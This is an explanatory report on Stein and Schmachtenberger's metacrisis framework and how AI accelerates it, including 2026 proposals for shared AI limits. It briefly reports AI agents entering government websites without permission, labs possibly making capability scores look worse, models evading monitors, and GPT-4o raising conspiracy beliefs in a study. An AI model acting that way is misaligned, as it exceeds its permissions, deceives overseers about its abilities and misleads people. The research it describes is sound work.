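# Zak Stein and Daniel Schmachtenberger on the metacrisis and AI risk

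## The two thinkers and the Consilience Project

Zak Stein is a philosopher of education, and Daniel Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk. They are colleagues at the Civilization Research Institute, a small American nonprofit, and on its online publication, the Consilience Project. Both hold that ecological damage, war, failing public knowledge and the dangers of artificial intelligence share underlying causes, and that AI makes those causes work faster. They call this whole situation the metacrisis. Much of their shared case appears in unsigned articles or long podcast interviews, so to tell their views apart, one must first understand how the project runs.

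### Stein and Schmachtenberger

Stein earned his doctorate at Harvard and works partly in psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. He co-founded Lectica, a nonprofit that, according to the Club of Rome's *Stein, Zachary*, works on the new measurement methods needed to thoroughly reform large-scale education and professional assessment. His book *Education in a Time Between Worlds* collects essays on the future of schools, technology and society. When the book was recent, a Musing Mind interview with him focused on his "13 Social Miracles", deliberately utopian policy proposals that range from a guaranteed basic income to global demilitarization. In May 2026, according to StationLM's *Dr. Zach Stein*, he and Theo Dawson appeared on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, and discussed how standardized tests had contributed to the metacrisis.

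Schmachtenberger's field is harder to name. *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a profile by Helena, one of the Consilience Project's founding partners, says his interests include catastrophic risk, the decay and collapse of civilizations, and collective action problems, in which people fail to cooperate even though they would all gain from it. He was also on the founding team of Neurohacker Collective, a supplement company. While Stein has published books and dozens of peer-reviewed papers, Schmachtenberger has presented his ideas mostly in interviews, some of them available in uncorrected transcripts.

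The Consilience Project's *About the Project* gives Schmachtenberger's role as "Project Strategy" and Stein's as "Editorial & Strategy", and lists neither man as a founder. The notes to The Great Simplification's *Values, Education, AI and the Metacrisis* call Stein "co-founder" of both the institute and the project, and Helena calls Schmachtenberger a "founding member". These labels are compatible, since the staff list describes present jobs rather than who started the project. Stein's title suggests that he works on the project's texts, but he shares that work with Alex Randall, Andrea Owe and Leah Elliott Hamilton, who also have editorial roles on the current team of 13.

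### Metacrisis, sensemaking and risk

The Consilience Project defines the metacrisis as "interconnected problems—and the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them". These problems include technological change, geopolitical instability, an ecological crisis and dependence on worldwide supply chains. The underlying dynamics had been added to the definition by 2024. In a 2021 text of *About the Project*, which survives in another copy, the word covered only the "interlocking, interrelated problems", though any solution had to take the dynamics behind them into account.

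That change affects everything built on the term, because using the word under the newer definition means accepting that the crises have a common source. A reader can accept that the climate is warming, that nuclear war is possible and that supply chains are fragile, and still doubt this. The project also suggests that the concept may serve as a "unified theory" of the present world. Stein has been more relaxed, saying in Singularity's *Transforming Education to Prevent Catastrophe*, a podcast from early 2023, that many causal pathways lead into the metacrisis and that accounts based on technology, media, education or economics can each be adequate.

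Sensemaking is how people and societies work out what is true and what matters. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*, Samo Burja, a political analyst on the project's startup team, defined it more narrowly as forming a coherent model of what is going on from what one knows about the world, whether or not one spells the model out. Schmachtenberger uses the word in much the same way but includes forecasting what a given strategy would bring about. He treats values separately, as "meaning making". In his scheme, people's choices rest on both sensemaking and meaning making, and governance coordinates those choices. A public that cannot agree on what is happening therefore cannot govern itself, even if its intentions are good.

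A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that damages whole societies. An existential risk is usually defined more narrowly, as the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The project's members tend to name the two together. Burja's examples were leaked bioweapons, superintelligent machines and ecological collapse, and he explained them all as externalities, which are harms an activity causes to people or nature outside it. He said societies could once safely ignore such harms, but that they grow with the power of the technology that produces them.

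### From the pandemic to the 2021 launch

Stein told Singularity that the project grew out of the crises that followed COVID-19, when he and his colleagues brought together researchers to find out what was going wrong with public information. They had already wanted to start a public conversation about threats to civilization, but concluded that this would be impossible while sensemaking was so poor. At first they tried to address the media directly, then turned to the causes of the confusion. The institute received its tax-exempt ruling in 2020, according to Granted AI's *Civilization Research Initiative*, which uses the institute's legal name. A slide deck for the planned project dates from August of that year, according to Sloww's *The Consilience Project 101*.

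Schmachtenberger gave the fullest statement of the project's aims in a conversation with the podcaster Jim Rutt, released as *Currents 030* of The Jim Rutt Show on April 22, 2021. The project's website had launched as an early test version about a week before they spoke.

Schmachtenberger's case began with the atomic bomb. Earlier civilizations had collapsed only locally, and war, though terrible, could still settle conflicts between empires. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers unwinnable and, for the first time, gave humans the means to cause a global collapse. The postwar order avoided another world war by linking economies and letting them all grow at once. After some 75 years, he argued, that growth was reaching the planet's limits, and economies had become so interdependent that a failure in one place could spread through the whole system, as the pandemic had begun to show.

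He concluded from this history that today's major problems result from how earlier generations solved theirs. The pursuit of wealth led to environmental damage, for example, and the pursuit of national security led to arms races. He attributed this pattern to defining problems too narrowly. If farmers used nitrogen fertilizer to grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide, the runoff could enlarge the dead zones in the ocean. If only some countries accept a carbon scheme, the countries that refuse may gain power over the ones that agree. People who expect to lose from a solution also lobby against it, so most of the effort goes into fighting.

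The examples show convincingly that a narrow fix can backfire, but not that most fixes do or that all the large problems arose this way. Infectious disease and poverty are far older than industrial growth, and vaccination ended smallpox without creating another problem of its size. The Civilization Research Institute has nonetheless adopted the claim. Its *Reality Check* (2025) argues that humanity's earlier problem-solving offers no precedent for adequate solutions to the new catastrophic risks.

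In 2021, Schmachtenberger wanted new institutions to come from the public, because he feared that whoever held the most powerful technology might otherwise impose them. To create them, the public would need better education and better news, which he regarded as preconditions of any open society. The project aimed to explain what education and news are for, how they had decayed and what adequate versions would look like, rather than to replace them.

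The Consilience Project planned three kinds of article. A "foundation series" would set out social theory, beginning with "Democracy and the Epistemic Commons". The epistemic commons is the shared information, institutions and habits on which public sensemaking depends. "Situational assessments" would apply the theory to current affairs, such as China's activity in East Africa. "MetaNews" would trace how each side of a polarized story had come to believe its version.

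The first MetaNews piece examined the rumor that someone was planting bricks at the George Floyd protests of 2020 to provoke violence. Depending on their politics, people blamed the far left, the far right or the police. Schmachtenberger said the team chose the case because it was easy. The story had lasted about two weeks, so they could process every news article on it, a couple of thousand in all, with a mix of machine-learning tools and human analysis. They tracked the rise of hashtags and found that some of what had looked spontaneous was not. Most of the confident claims, on every side, had little evidence behind them, and some questions stayed open. The piece is an attractive demonstration, but the labor needed to cover two weeks of one rumor suggests that the method was far from ready for a subject like climate change or vaccines.

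The project's second branch was meant to build a movement. Helena's *The Consilience Project*, written for the launch, describes plans that include prizes for unsolved problems and forums for good-faith debate. Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show that a staff shortage was holding this branch back. He also said the project would close after five years and publish a post-mortem, because an organization that exists to solve a problem acquires a reason never to finish solving it.

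### The institute, its money and the slower pace

The Consilience Project now states, on a page with a 2026 copyright notice, that it no longer releases articles on a regular schedule but will go on publishing "at varying intervals". Alex Randall, one of the editors, explained on the podcast Denizen that the articles quickly found a large audience, the institute behind them received many requests, and the small staff moved to other work. The site became a place for occasional big ideas.

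Stein and Schmachtenberger's Civilization Research Institute describes its purpose as preventing civilizational risks and improving social coordination. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute* lists three program areas. One is the Consilience Project, which publishes public articles. Another is research on catastrophic risk and the design of social systems, some of which circulates only in private white papers. The third is advice to leaders in government, business and civil society.

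The project is funded by donations. It promises no paywall, no advertising and no sale of readers' data, refuses money from anyone who wants to influence its content, and says it will publish its tax filings. The Consilience Project says that if these rules keep funds short, it will "simply be smaller and do less". The rules remove the commercial pressures that Schmachtenberger blames for bad media, but still leave a small nonprofit dependent on a few large donors. Granted AI counts $4.1 million in foundation grants to the institute from three funders.

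### Who wrote what

The Consilience Project publishes its articles without bylines, attributing them all to "the collective authorship of the House," and gives four reasons. Readers have to engage with the content because they have no author to like or distrust. Writers can be truthful without fearing for their careers or that political retaliation will threaten their safety. No one is tempted by ego to slant an article toward what is popular. Staff will also support every piece instead of favoring the ones they lead.

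That last reason presupposes that individual articles have lead authors, whose names the project withholds. The policy also disadvantages readers, who cannot check whether the writer of a piece on, say, monetary policy knows the subject. They can rely only on the institute's word and the article's sources.

A disclaimer adds that an article does not necessarily represent the view of every team member, and that members' personal posts do not represent the project. The views in the articles belong to the institute, which takes full responsibility for them. Readers therefore cannot credit an article to Stein or Schmachtenberger alone unless he or a colleague has said that he wrote it. An article about schools or child development may sound like Stein, but resemblance is weak evidence when colleagues share a vocabulary and edit one another's work.

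Colleagues have sometimes said who contributed to a paper or whose views it reflects. In the rough transcript of his interview, Burja appears to say that he contributed to "Democracy and the Epistemic Commons". Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, told listeners that the long paper "Development in Progress" reflects Schmachtenberger's current thinking. Her remark is good evidence that he agrees with the paper, but it does not establish that he wrote it. Randall, who joined her to discuss the paper, spoke throughout of what "we" had tried to do.

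### The joint record

No recorded conversation that includes both men has been found, though one may exist. They appear separately on a page of 2022 videos from The Consilience Project. Schmachtenberger has five entries, three with Hagens and two with the channel Rebel Wisdom. Stein has one, a talk on bad-faith communication with The Stoa on June 6. The closest to a joint recording is Collective Insights' *Beyond IQ, Understanding Intelligence and Higher Stages of Human Development* (2017), an interview with Stein on Neurohacker Collective's podcast. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Collective Insights* shows that Schmachtenberger hosted other episodes, but its entry for Stein's doesn't list a host.

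The separate interviews have their own weakness as evidence. The Consilience Project's 2021 list of team members and advisers includes Rutt, Hagens, Stefanotti and David Fuller of Rebel Wisdom. Rutt was open about this and warned his audience before the Burja interview that he meant to help tell the story more than to challenge it. Such conversations reliably show what the two men think, but they include few hard questions.

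The collaboration is visible mainly through the institute and through what each man takes from the other. Before the project existed, according to Musing Mind, Stein sat on Neurohacker Collective's scientific advisory board and collaborated there with Schmachtenberger. In 2023 Stein credited "Daniel and others" with naming the sensemaking crisis, and he spoke of the "generator functions" of the metacrisis, Schmachtenberger's term for the few structural causes said to produce many different catastrophic risks.

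Schmachtenberger also borrowed from Stein. On The Jim Rutt Show, he cited his colleague Stein ("Jack Stein" in the transcript) for the idea of "civilizational autopoiesis" when explaining what education does for a society. Autopoiesis is a biological term for the way a living system keeps producing itself. Applied to a civilization, it means surviving by passing on to each generation the abilities the civilization needs to run. Stein used the same idea in his interview with Singularity, where "autopoietic reproduction" was apparently mistranscribed as "art of poetic reproduction".

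## Why they think AI accelerates the metacrisis

Schmachtenberger set out his argument about AI in May 2023, in a conversation with Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification. He holds that humanity's largest risks have common causes, chiefly competition between groups that pursue narrow goals and leave others to deal with the harm. He argues that AI makes nearly all of these groups more capable at once, so even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can worsen war, pollution and the other risks. He also thinks a power strong enough to stop this could become a tyranny.

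The step-by-step argument about AI comes from Schmachtenberger. Stein accepts several different accounts of the metacrisis, which fits poorly with the idea that one dynamic underlies everything.

### Narrow goals and competition

Schmachtenberger thinks that the generator functions behind the metacrisis produce so many dangers that removing one hardly helps. Preventing an AI catastrophe would still leave the threat of engineered pandemics, and saving the fisheries would not stop people from ruining the soil. He said that treating the risks one at a time gains only "a tiny bit of time".

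Hagens had seen the world economy's compulsion to grow as the root cause. Schmachtenberger attributed that compulsion to something more basic: "Narrow goal achieving is the underlying generative dynamic." On this view, growth is a by-product of each actor's pursuit of security, money or status, since a surplus helps with all three. One country's gain in security also makes its neighbor less secure, so the neighbor responds, and both end up consuming more. Narrow goals can cause harm even when the intentions are good. If an agency's budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds, its staff have a reason to favor pesticides even if these kill pollinators, which nobody has made them responsible for protecting.

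Competition then puts anyone who tries to do better at a disadvantage. A mining company that paid to replace what it extracted and to avoid polluting would have to charge far more than its rivals. Schmachtenberger said of such costs, "either everybody has to or nobody can". This is a multipolar trap, where each actor sensibly pursues its own interest and all of them end up worse off. People often call it Moloch, after the destructive god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

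He illustrated the trap with the plow. Suppose one people reveres the buffalo and refuses to yoke and beat it. Neighbors who plow with animals get more food, grow in number, survive the bad years and eventually displace the people who refused. He said a technology that gives this kind of advantage becomes "obligate".

Schmachtenberger argued that markets select for recklessness among technology developers in the same way. A company that studies the risks carefully spends time and money doing so, while a rival that plays them down reaches the market first and can use its revenue to lobby over the rules. If harm follows, the company may pay a fine while its executives keep their gains. This describes much of the software industry well, but the advantage of carelessness depends on a market's rules as well as on competition. Drug companies also compete fiercely, and in most countries they must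 test a medicine before selling it.

### What AI adds

Most powerful technologies help with a limited range of tasks. A nuclear weapon, for example, does not make its owner better at biology. Schmachtenberger called AI "omni use" because computation can improve drones, propaganda, financial systems, bioengineering and the chips that run the next AI system. He contrasted it with "dual use" technologies, which have one civilian and one military side. A system that searches for medicines can also search for poisons, and software that makes supply chains efficient can show an attacker where to break them. AI makes such harmful uses easier for other people, whatever its developers intended.

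He therefore distinguished two dangers. An autonomous AI that escapes human control and pursues its own goals is one of the risks in the metacrisis. AI is also "an accelerant to all of them" when armies, governments and companies use it, because it helps them pursue the goals they already have.

Researchers often use "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do what its developers intend. If the developer is a company that profits by passing costs to others, a perfectly obedient AI will help it do so. Schmachtenberger argued that adding more targets, such as equality and carbon emissions, would not solve the problem, because a powerful optimizer can still damage whatever those targets omit. He concluded that only a group whose own goal was "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could safely build increasingly general AI, a standard that no existing company or government meets.

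His environmental example was the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If AI lowers the cost of mining, deposits that were not worth digging become profitable. Hagens said that energy efficiency had risen by 36 percent since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63 percent. Those figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth, because energy use might have risen even more without the efficiency gains.

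A larger difficulty with this argument is that AI also helps people who are trying to reduce harm. Schmachtenberger himself listed better batteries, crops that absorb more carbon and treatments for cancer. His conclusion holds only if harmful uses outpace helpful ones, which he expects because profit steers development and destroying is often easier than protecting. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* gives a military example: Iran's drones cost less than $50,000 each in 2024, while the Patriot missiles used against them cost $4 million. That gap doesn't show whether harmful uses will outpace helpful ones in medicine, energy or computer security.

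### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger thinks the world is tending toward one of two attractors, the term in dynamic systems for states toward which a system tends to move. The first is catastrophe, which results if many groups keep competing with ever stronger technology. An authority strong enough to restrain them all would lead to the second, dystopia, because nobody could check that authority when it failed or became corrupt. He counted an AI-run economy that tracked every externality as a dystopia.

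The third attractor is a stable future that avoids both. Schmachtenberger described it as a new system of collective intelligence, wiser than markets or today's democracy, that could coordinate the whole world while keeping checks on power. AI would support this system much as the printing press supported democracy. He has pointed to Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a step in this direction.

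These qualities describe a destination, but calling it an attractor also requires identifying the forces that would bring societies there and keep them there. Schmachtenberger admitted in 2023 that putting the idea into practice was "a real tricky thing" and that current trends did not look good. The choice between chaos and tyranny is also less stark within a country. In his own example, a state protects its forests by law, which a democracy can do without becoming a dystopia. His dilemma is hardest between countries, because no state can impose such laws on all of them.

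### A trap with two laboratories

An example with invented payoffs shows how the trap works. Two AI laboratories must each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives one laboratory's payoffs, where higher numbers are better, and the other laboratory faces the same payoffs.

| This laboratory's choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

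Without a penalty, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A penalty of 2 for racing makes pausing the better choice, because a laboratory that pauses then gets 3 instead of 2 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

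A laboratory gains exactly 1 by racing in either case, so a penalty above 1 would be enough to deter it if every violation were caught. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty must be more than 2. How well a rule deters racing depends on detection as much as on punishment.

Schmachtenberger described another way out when he said that mutually assured destruction made winning a nuclear war the same as losing it. Suppose a laboratory that raced alone expected only 2 instead of 4, because its own AI would endanger it too. Each laboratory would then prefer to pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

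The laboratories don't become wiser or less selfish in any of these versions. The example supports enforceable rules or better evidence of danger, but it isn't by itself a reason to remake civilization. Schmachtenberger's case for deeper change also rests on the claims that nobody can enforce such rules between rival powers, which may cheat in secret, without dangerously concentrating power, and that there are too many traps to fix one by one.

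### Reality Check and the record of reform

In *Reality Check*, dated January 30, 2025, the Civilization Research Institute argues for deeper change. It argues that past reforms offer no precedent and calls the best established methods of changing the world, from business to diplomacy, "primary causes of the metacrisis".

The institute repeats a joke that the fastest way to increase AI risk is to start a nonprofit dedicated to solving it. OpenAI and Anthropic serve as examples. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to reduce the risks of market-driven AI, then created a for-profit company and joined the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to work on safety, then took money from Google and Amazon and became another competitor.

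The outline is right, but some of the figures are inaccurate. The institute says OpenAI started with $100 million from Elon Musk, whereas OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had given it less than $45 million. The institute also says Anthropic took $450 million from Google, but that was the total of a May 2023 funding round that Spark Capital led and Google joined. Schmachtenberger had put Google's contribution at $300 million in 2023. He also called OpenAI a "wholly-owned subsidiary of Microsoft", which it never was, though Microsoft was a major investor.

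The pattern holds despite these errors, but it cannot show how the race would have gone without the two companies. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and less cautious developers might have taken their place.

Some of the institute's broader claims are accurate but incomplete. It says that the number of people in extreme poverty is about the same as in 1800. The world then had about one billion people and now has more than eight billion, so the share has fallen by roughly seven-eighths. The institute also says that nuclear arsenals are thousands of times deadlier than at the start of the Cold War. But then only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had very few. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. The institute replies that arms control moved the competition from warheads to faster and more accurate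 missiles. That is a fair warning about limits with a narrow scope, but the reductions still have value.

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is harder to reconcile with the thesis. The institute stresses that DuPont, the main maker of the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, resisted a ban until it had patented substitutes. Some substitutes still harmed the ozone layer, and later ones warmed the climate. But governments agreed under the treaty to phase out the first substitutes and, in 2016, to cut the later ones. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which works like the penalty in the laboratory example. The ozone layer is now recovering, and the treaty worked without a world government.

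The institute reasonably answers that reform succeeds mostly when it threatens no powerful interest. By its figures, CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while eight of the world's eleven most valuable companies were competing in AI. The ozone treaty shows that countries can escape a multipolar trap, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so when the world's most valuable companies stand to lose.

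### One root cause or many problems

Critics can fairly object that the framework is unclear about what causes the metacrisis. In the 2023 conversation alone, Schmachtenberger traced it to narrow goals, to intelligence without wisdom and, following the physicist David Bohm, to a habit of seeing parts instead of wholes. *Reality Check* offers a longer list, including perverse incentives, multipolar traps, ruthless leaders and public conformity. Schmachtenberger could reply that these describe one process at different levels, but then it would be hard to say what evidence could count against him. He could treat a failed reform as confirmation and still argue that a successful one may have caused harm that nobody has measured yet.

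Treating narrow goals as the single root cause also explains too much, because nearly everything people do has a narrow goal. The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasitic disease, had one target and a simple measure of progress, and the institute praises it as a success. Narrow goals cannot distinguish harmful projects from good ones unless the explanation also includes something about power, incentives or scale.

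Specialized solutions such as vaccine stockpiles, carbon prices and inspections of AI laboratories work in different ways, and a person can support all three without a theory of civilization. Schmachtenberger replies that such measures only delay catastrophe. But nobody has shown that the delay would be short, and people could use it to find better solutions.

People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI risk is debated, have discussed the framework little, although many of its ideas are familiar there. Writers on AI governance have long worried about races between developers and about how one global risk can worsen another. The best reason to add the metacrisis to their work is that it would change what they look for. They would study how a failure in one system, such as finance or energy, could spread to others. They would ask whether the society directing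 AI has good goals, as well as whether the AI follows them. They would give as much attention to preventing oppression as to stopping a race, so anyone who proposed a powerful regulator would also have to explain who could restrain it. These changes would be useful even if the crises have many separate causes.

### Shared limits on AI in 2026

In 2023 Schmachtenberger said that agreement was a way out of a multipolar trap, and he hoped enough people would agree to slow AI down. In late 2026 leading laboratories began publicly discussing such an agreement. Their proposals could be treated as a test of his argument, but that interpretation does not come from him or Stein.

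*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* (Mink) describes a September essay by Jakub Pachocki, who wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI then acted alone, pausing training of its most advanced models after its agents had entered government websites without permission. It also held back a new model, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Competition evidently does not force a laboratory to race at every moment, but OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", as one would expect from the trap when a company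 pauses alone.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry. Laboratories would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also praised competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they faced a version of Schmachtenberger's dilemma, in which both too much and too little competition are dangerous. Their statement did not set a first limit or name an inspector or penalty, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

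Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but warned that the text-prediction measure covers only the first stage of training. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on text prediction but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on text prediction would have stopped the weaker model first.

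Kaplan also warned that a laboratory could make its score look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws a further concern from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use a pause to find better training methods. The institute made the same complaint about arms control, where a limit on warheads shifted the race to missiles. Kaplan proposes tracking more measures at once: overall ability after training, skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research.

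More measures would help only if outsiders could trust the numbers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. That would make cheating easier to detect at Anthropic, but it does not bind other laboratories. Inspection without a penalty would not change the payoffs in the two-laboratory example if each laboratory decided only once. It could still help over repeated decisions, because a laboratory would have less to lose by pausing first if it could quickly see a rival break the limit and resume its own work.

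## What the Consilience Project says about knowledge, technology and progress

Any agreement to limit AI depends on people agreeing about what the systems can do. The Consilience Project has argued since 2021 that open societies are losing the ability to reach such agreement. It also argues that technology changes what people value, and that the usual idea of progress leaves out much of the harm. Because its articles are unsigned, this report attributes their arguments to the institute, except where Stein or Schmachtenberger has made them in person.

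### How true facts can mislead

*Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021) argues that a king can govern well if he and his advisers are well informed, but a democracy depends on well-informed voters. They need a fair idea of which problems matter, which policies work and which leaders have failed. Nobody can check all of this alone, so they rely on newspapers, schools, universities and open debate. The project argues that these have decayed in the United States, as local newspapers closed, large news companies became more partisan and a good university education stayed out of most people's reach. A confused public then chooses badly, and powerful people gain more power because nobody holds them back.

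The historical evidence for this is thin. The project cites Weimar Germany and the Second Spanish Republic as democracies that failed because they lacked a healthy public culture. But Weimar also had a depression and Spain had a military revolt, so neither case isolates the effect of public culture.

In *How to Mislead with Facts*, the project calls fact-checking necessary but insufficient, because people can mislead without saying anything false. They can leave out the context of a fact, such as how researchers measured it, pick only the facts that suit them, or use emotional language that makes one conclusion seem inevitable. A fact-checker's approval can make this worse, since people give more weight to a verified fact.

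Life expectancy, which the project discusses in a later paper, is a good example. Suppose 40 of every 100 children die at birth and the other 60 live to be 60. Life expectancy is then 36 years. If better medicine cuts the deaths at birth to 4 and everyone else still dies at 60, life expectancy rises to almost 58. A politician could truthfully announce a gain of more than 21 years, and many listeners would wrongly conclude that adults were living much longer.

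The project uses this point to question how much the real increase in life expectancy proves. It adds that many people spend their extra years ill or lonely, and that American life expectancy began to fall after 2014. But its own account is selective too. According to Our World in Data, a five-year-old in England and Wales could expect to live to about 55 in 1841 and can now expect to reach about 82, so people who survive infancy also live much longer than they used to. American life expectancy has since recovered, reaching a record 79 years in 2024. The survival of so many more children is also a great good, and should itself count as progress.

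### Education, propaganda and mistrust

The project distinguishes teachers from propagandists by what they do about knowing more than their audience. Both may use accurate facts, but a teacher tries to reduce the difference in knowledge so that students can eventually judge the matter for themselves and even disagree, while a propagandist preserves it to get people to believe or do something. Stein drew the same distinction under his own name in an interview with the podcast Deep Transformation, recorded in November 2022.

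The distinction is hard to apply because intentions are hard to observe. A more practical sign is whether the audience gets the means to check what it hears, including the best evidence against it. By that standard, a public health campaign could be education or propaganda, depending on how it treats people's doubts.

*The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* explains how mistrust can grow once people stop expecting honesty. The project defines good faith communication as communication that aims at mutual understanding and leaves people more willing to keep talking. Bad faith communication aims only at a result, such as agreement or "likes", and leaves people less willing to continue.

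The spiral begins when people on one side decide they cannot trust their opponents. They refuse to engage honestly, often because they think it would be wrong to legitimize a dangerous group. Their opponents take the refusal as proof of bad faith and respond in kind. Each group then expects its members to show hostility to the other, and anyone who tries to make peace risks being thrown out. Social media companies profit from the conflict because it holds people's attention. Officials and journalists adopt the same tactics and lose public trust. Eventually people can no longer settle disputes by talking, which leaves violence or an authority that imposes order.

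The project warns that naive good faith is dangerous when the other side is dishonest, and that people can fake every sign of sincerity. It aims to keep communication possible, a more modest goal than getting people to trust everyone, and begins with interests that both sides share, such as survival.

The early steps are plausible and familiar from ordinary quarrels. The last step is much less certain, because many democracies have survived long periods of bitter and dishonest politics. The project offers no way to tell when a society is close to the point where it can no longer recover.

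### Testing the argument with AI

Conversations with AI provide a test, since a chatbot can produce relevant facts faster than any human propagandist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

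These results support the project's fear that facts, or statements that look like facts, can be used as weapons. They give less support to its emphasis on microtargeting, or fitting propaganda to each person, because personalization made little difference. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas voters at home can stop reading.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average. The experiments involved 2,190 Americans, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because the chatbot worked mainly by answering each person's own reasons with evidence, which many people had assumed conspiracy believers would ignore.

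Costello and colleagues then tested in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) whether AI could also strengthen such beliefs. In the study, 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

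When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. This counts against the project's suggestion that misleading with facts might be even easier than lying. Judging by this experiment, at least, ordinary accuracy checks may be more useful than the project allows. But GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a more capable one might be better at misleading people with the truth.

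### Do tools carry values?

In *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022), the project says much of the technology industry believes that a tool is neutral and only its user matters. It summarizes Facebook's attitude as connecting people and leaving the rest to them. The reasoning is that a hammer can build a house or break a window, and society holds the person responsible. One might reason the same way about an AI model, since it can strengthen or weaken a false belief.

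The project replies that a tool changes its user even when it works as intended. A phone's navigation system gets people where they want to go, but they may lose their sense of direction and come to feel unsafe without the phone. A bathroom scale gives an accurate weight, but by making that number so easy to see, its designers unintentionally encouraged people to treat weight as the main measure of health, although blood pressure and fitness are often more informative.

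Tools also change what other people expect. At first anyone could do without a smartphone, but as friends, employers and shops came to rely on them, going without one became difficult. New tools also lead to further tools, and together they form an environment that people adapt to. The project therefore wants designers to consider whole groups of connected technologies instead of single products.

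The Consilience Project proposes axiological design, which means designing technology with explicit attention to the values it will instil in its users. It contrasts this with "nihilistic design", in which designers treat values as outside their responsibility. It rejects both the older belief that all new technology is good and the opposite belief that all of it is bad. Stein discussed the article with Jim Rutt under his own name. According to the project's summary, *Ending Nihilistic Design*, they covered the skills people lose to technology, Facebook as a case study and the difficulty of predicting remote effects.

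An experiment on the social network X supports the central claim. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to reorder the posts that 1,256 people saw during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents, while others saw more. Those who saw fewer came to feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small, and the study was too short to show whether it would last.

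The project had proposed a similar change in *Development in Progress* (2024). It suggested that social networks should promote posts that people on opposing sides both like, so that writers would gain an audience by finding common ground. This is one of the project's most practical ideas, because a company could test it.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The project cites a correlation between the availability of bathroom scales and cases of anorexia, but this does not show that scales caused the illness. It also admits that the same digital technology can spread power or concentrate it, depending on how people build and use it. China uses the internet for political control, while in the United States a few companies use it for profit. People who think technology is neutral could reasonably cite that example too. The evidence best fits a middle position, in which a technology's design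 makes some uses and habits more likely, but laws and users' choices still matter a great deal.

Axiological design also requires someone to choose the values. The project names sanity, dignity and justice as limits for designers to respect, but people disagree about what justice requires, and a company that shapes its users' values for their own good would hold an uncomfortable amount of power. The project acknowledges that designers need ways to handle ethical disagreement but doesn't supply one. Designers also can't plan for unpredictable effects, so they would have to keep watching a product after its release and be willing to change it. The article raises only two possibilities for generative AI, that it could destroy shared knowledge through fake images and recordings or that it could give people summaries of the world's information suited to their needs.

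### Progress and its side effects

*Development in Progress* applies the same concern to civilization as a whole. Schmachtenberger's connection to this paper is unusually clear. The Great Simplification calls him a co-author on the page for his interview about it, *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress* (2024), and he said in the interview that he "played a role" in writing the paper with the team.

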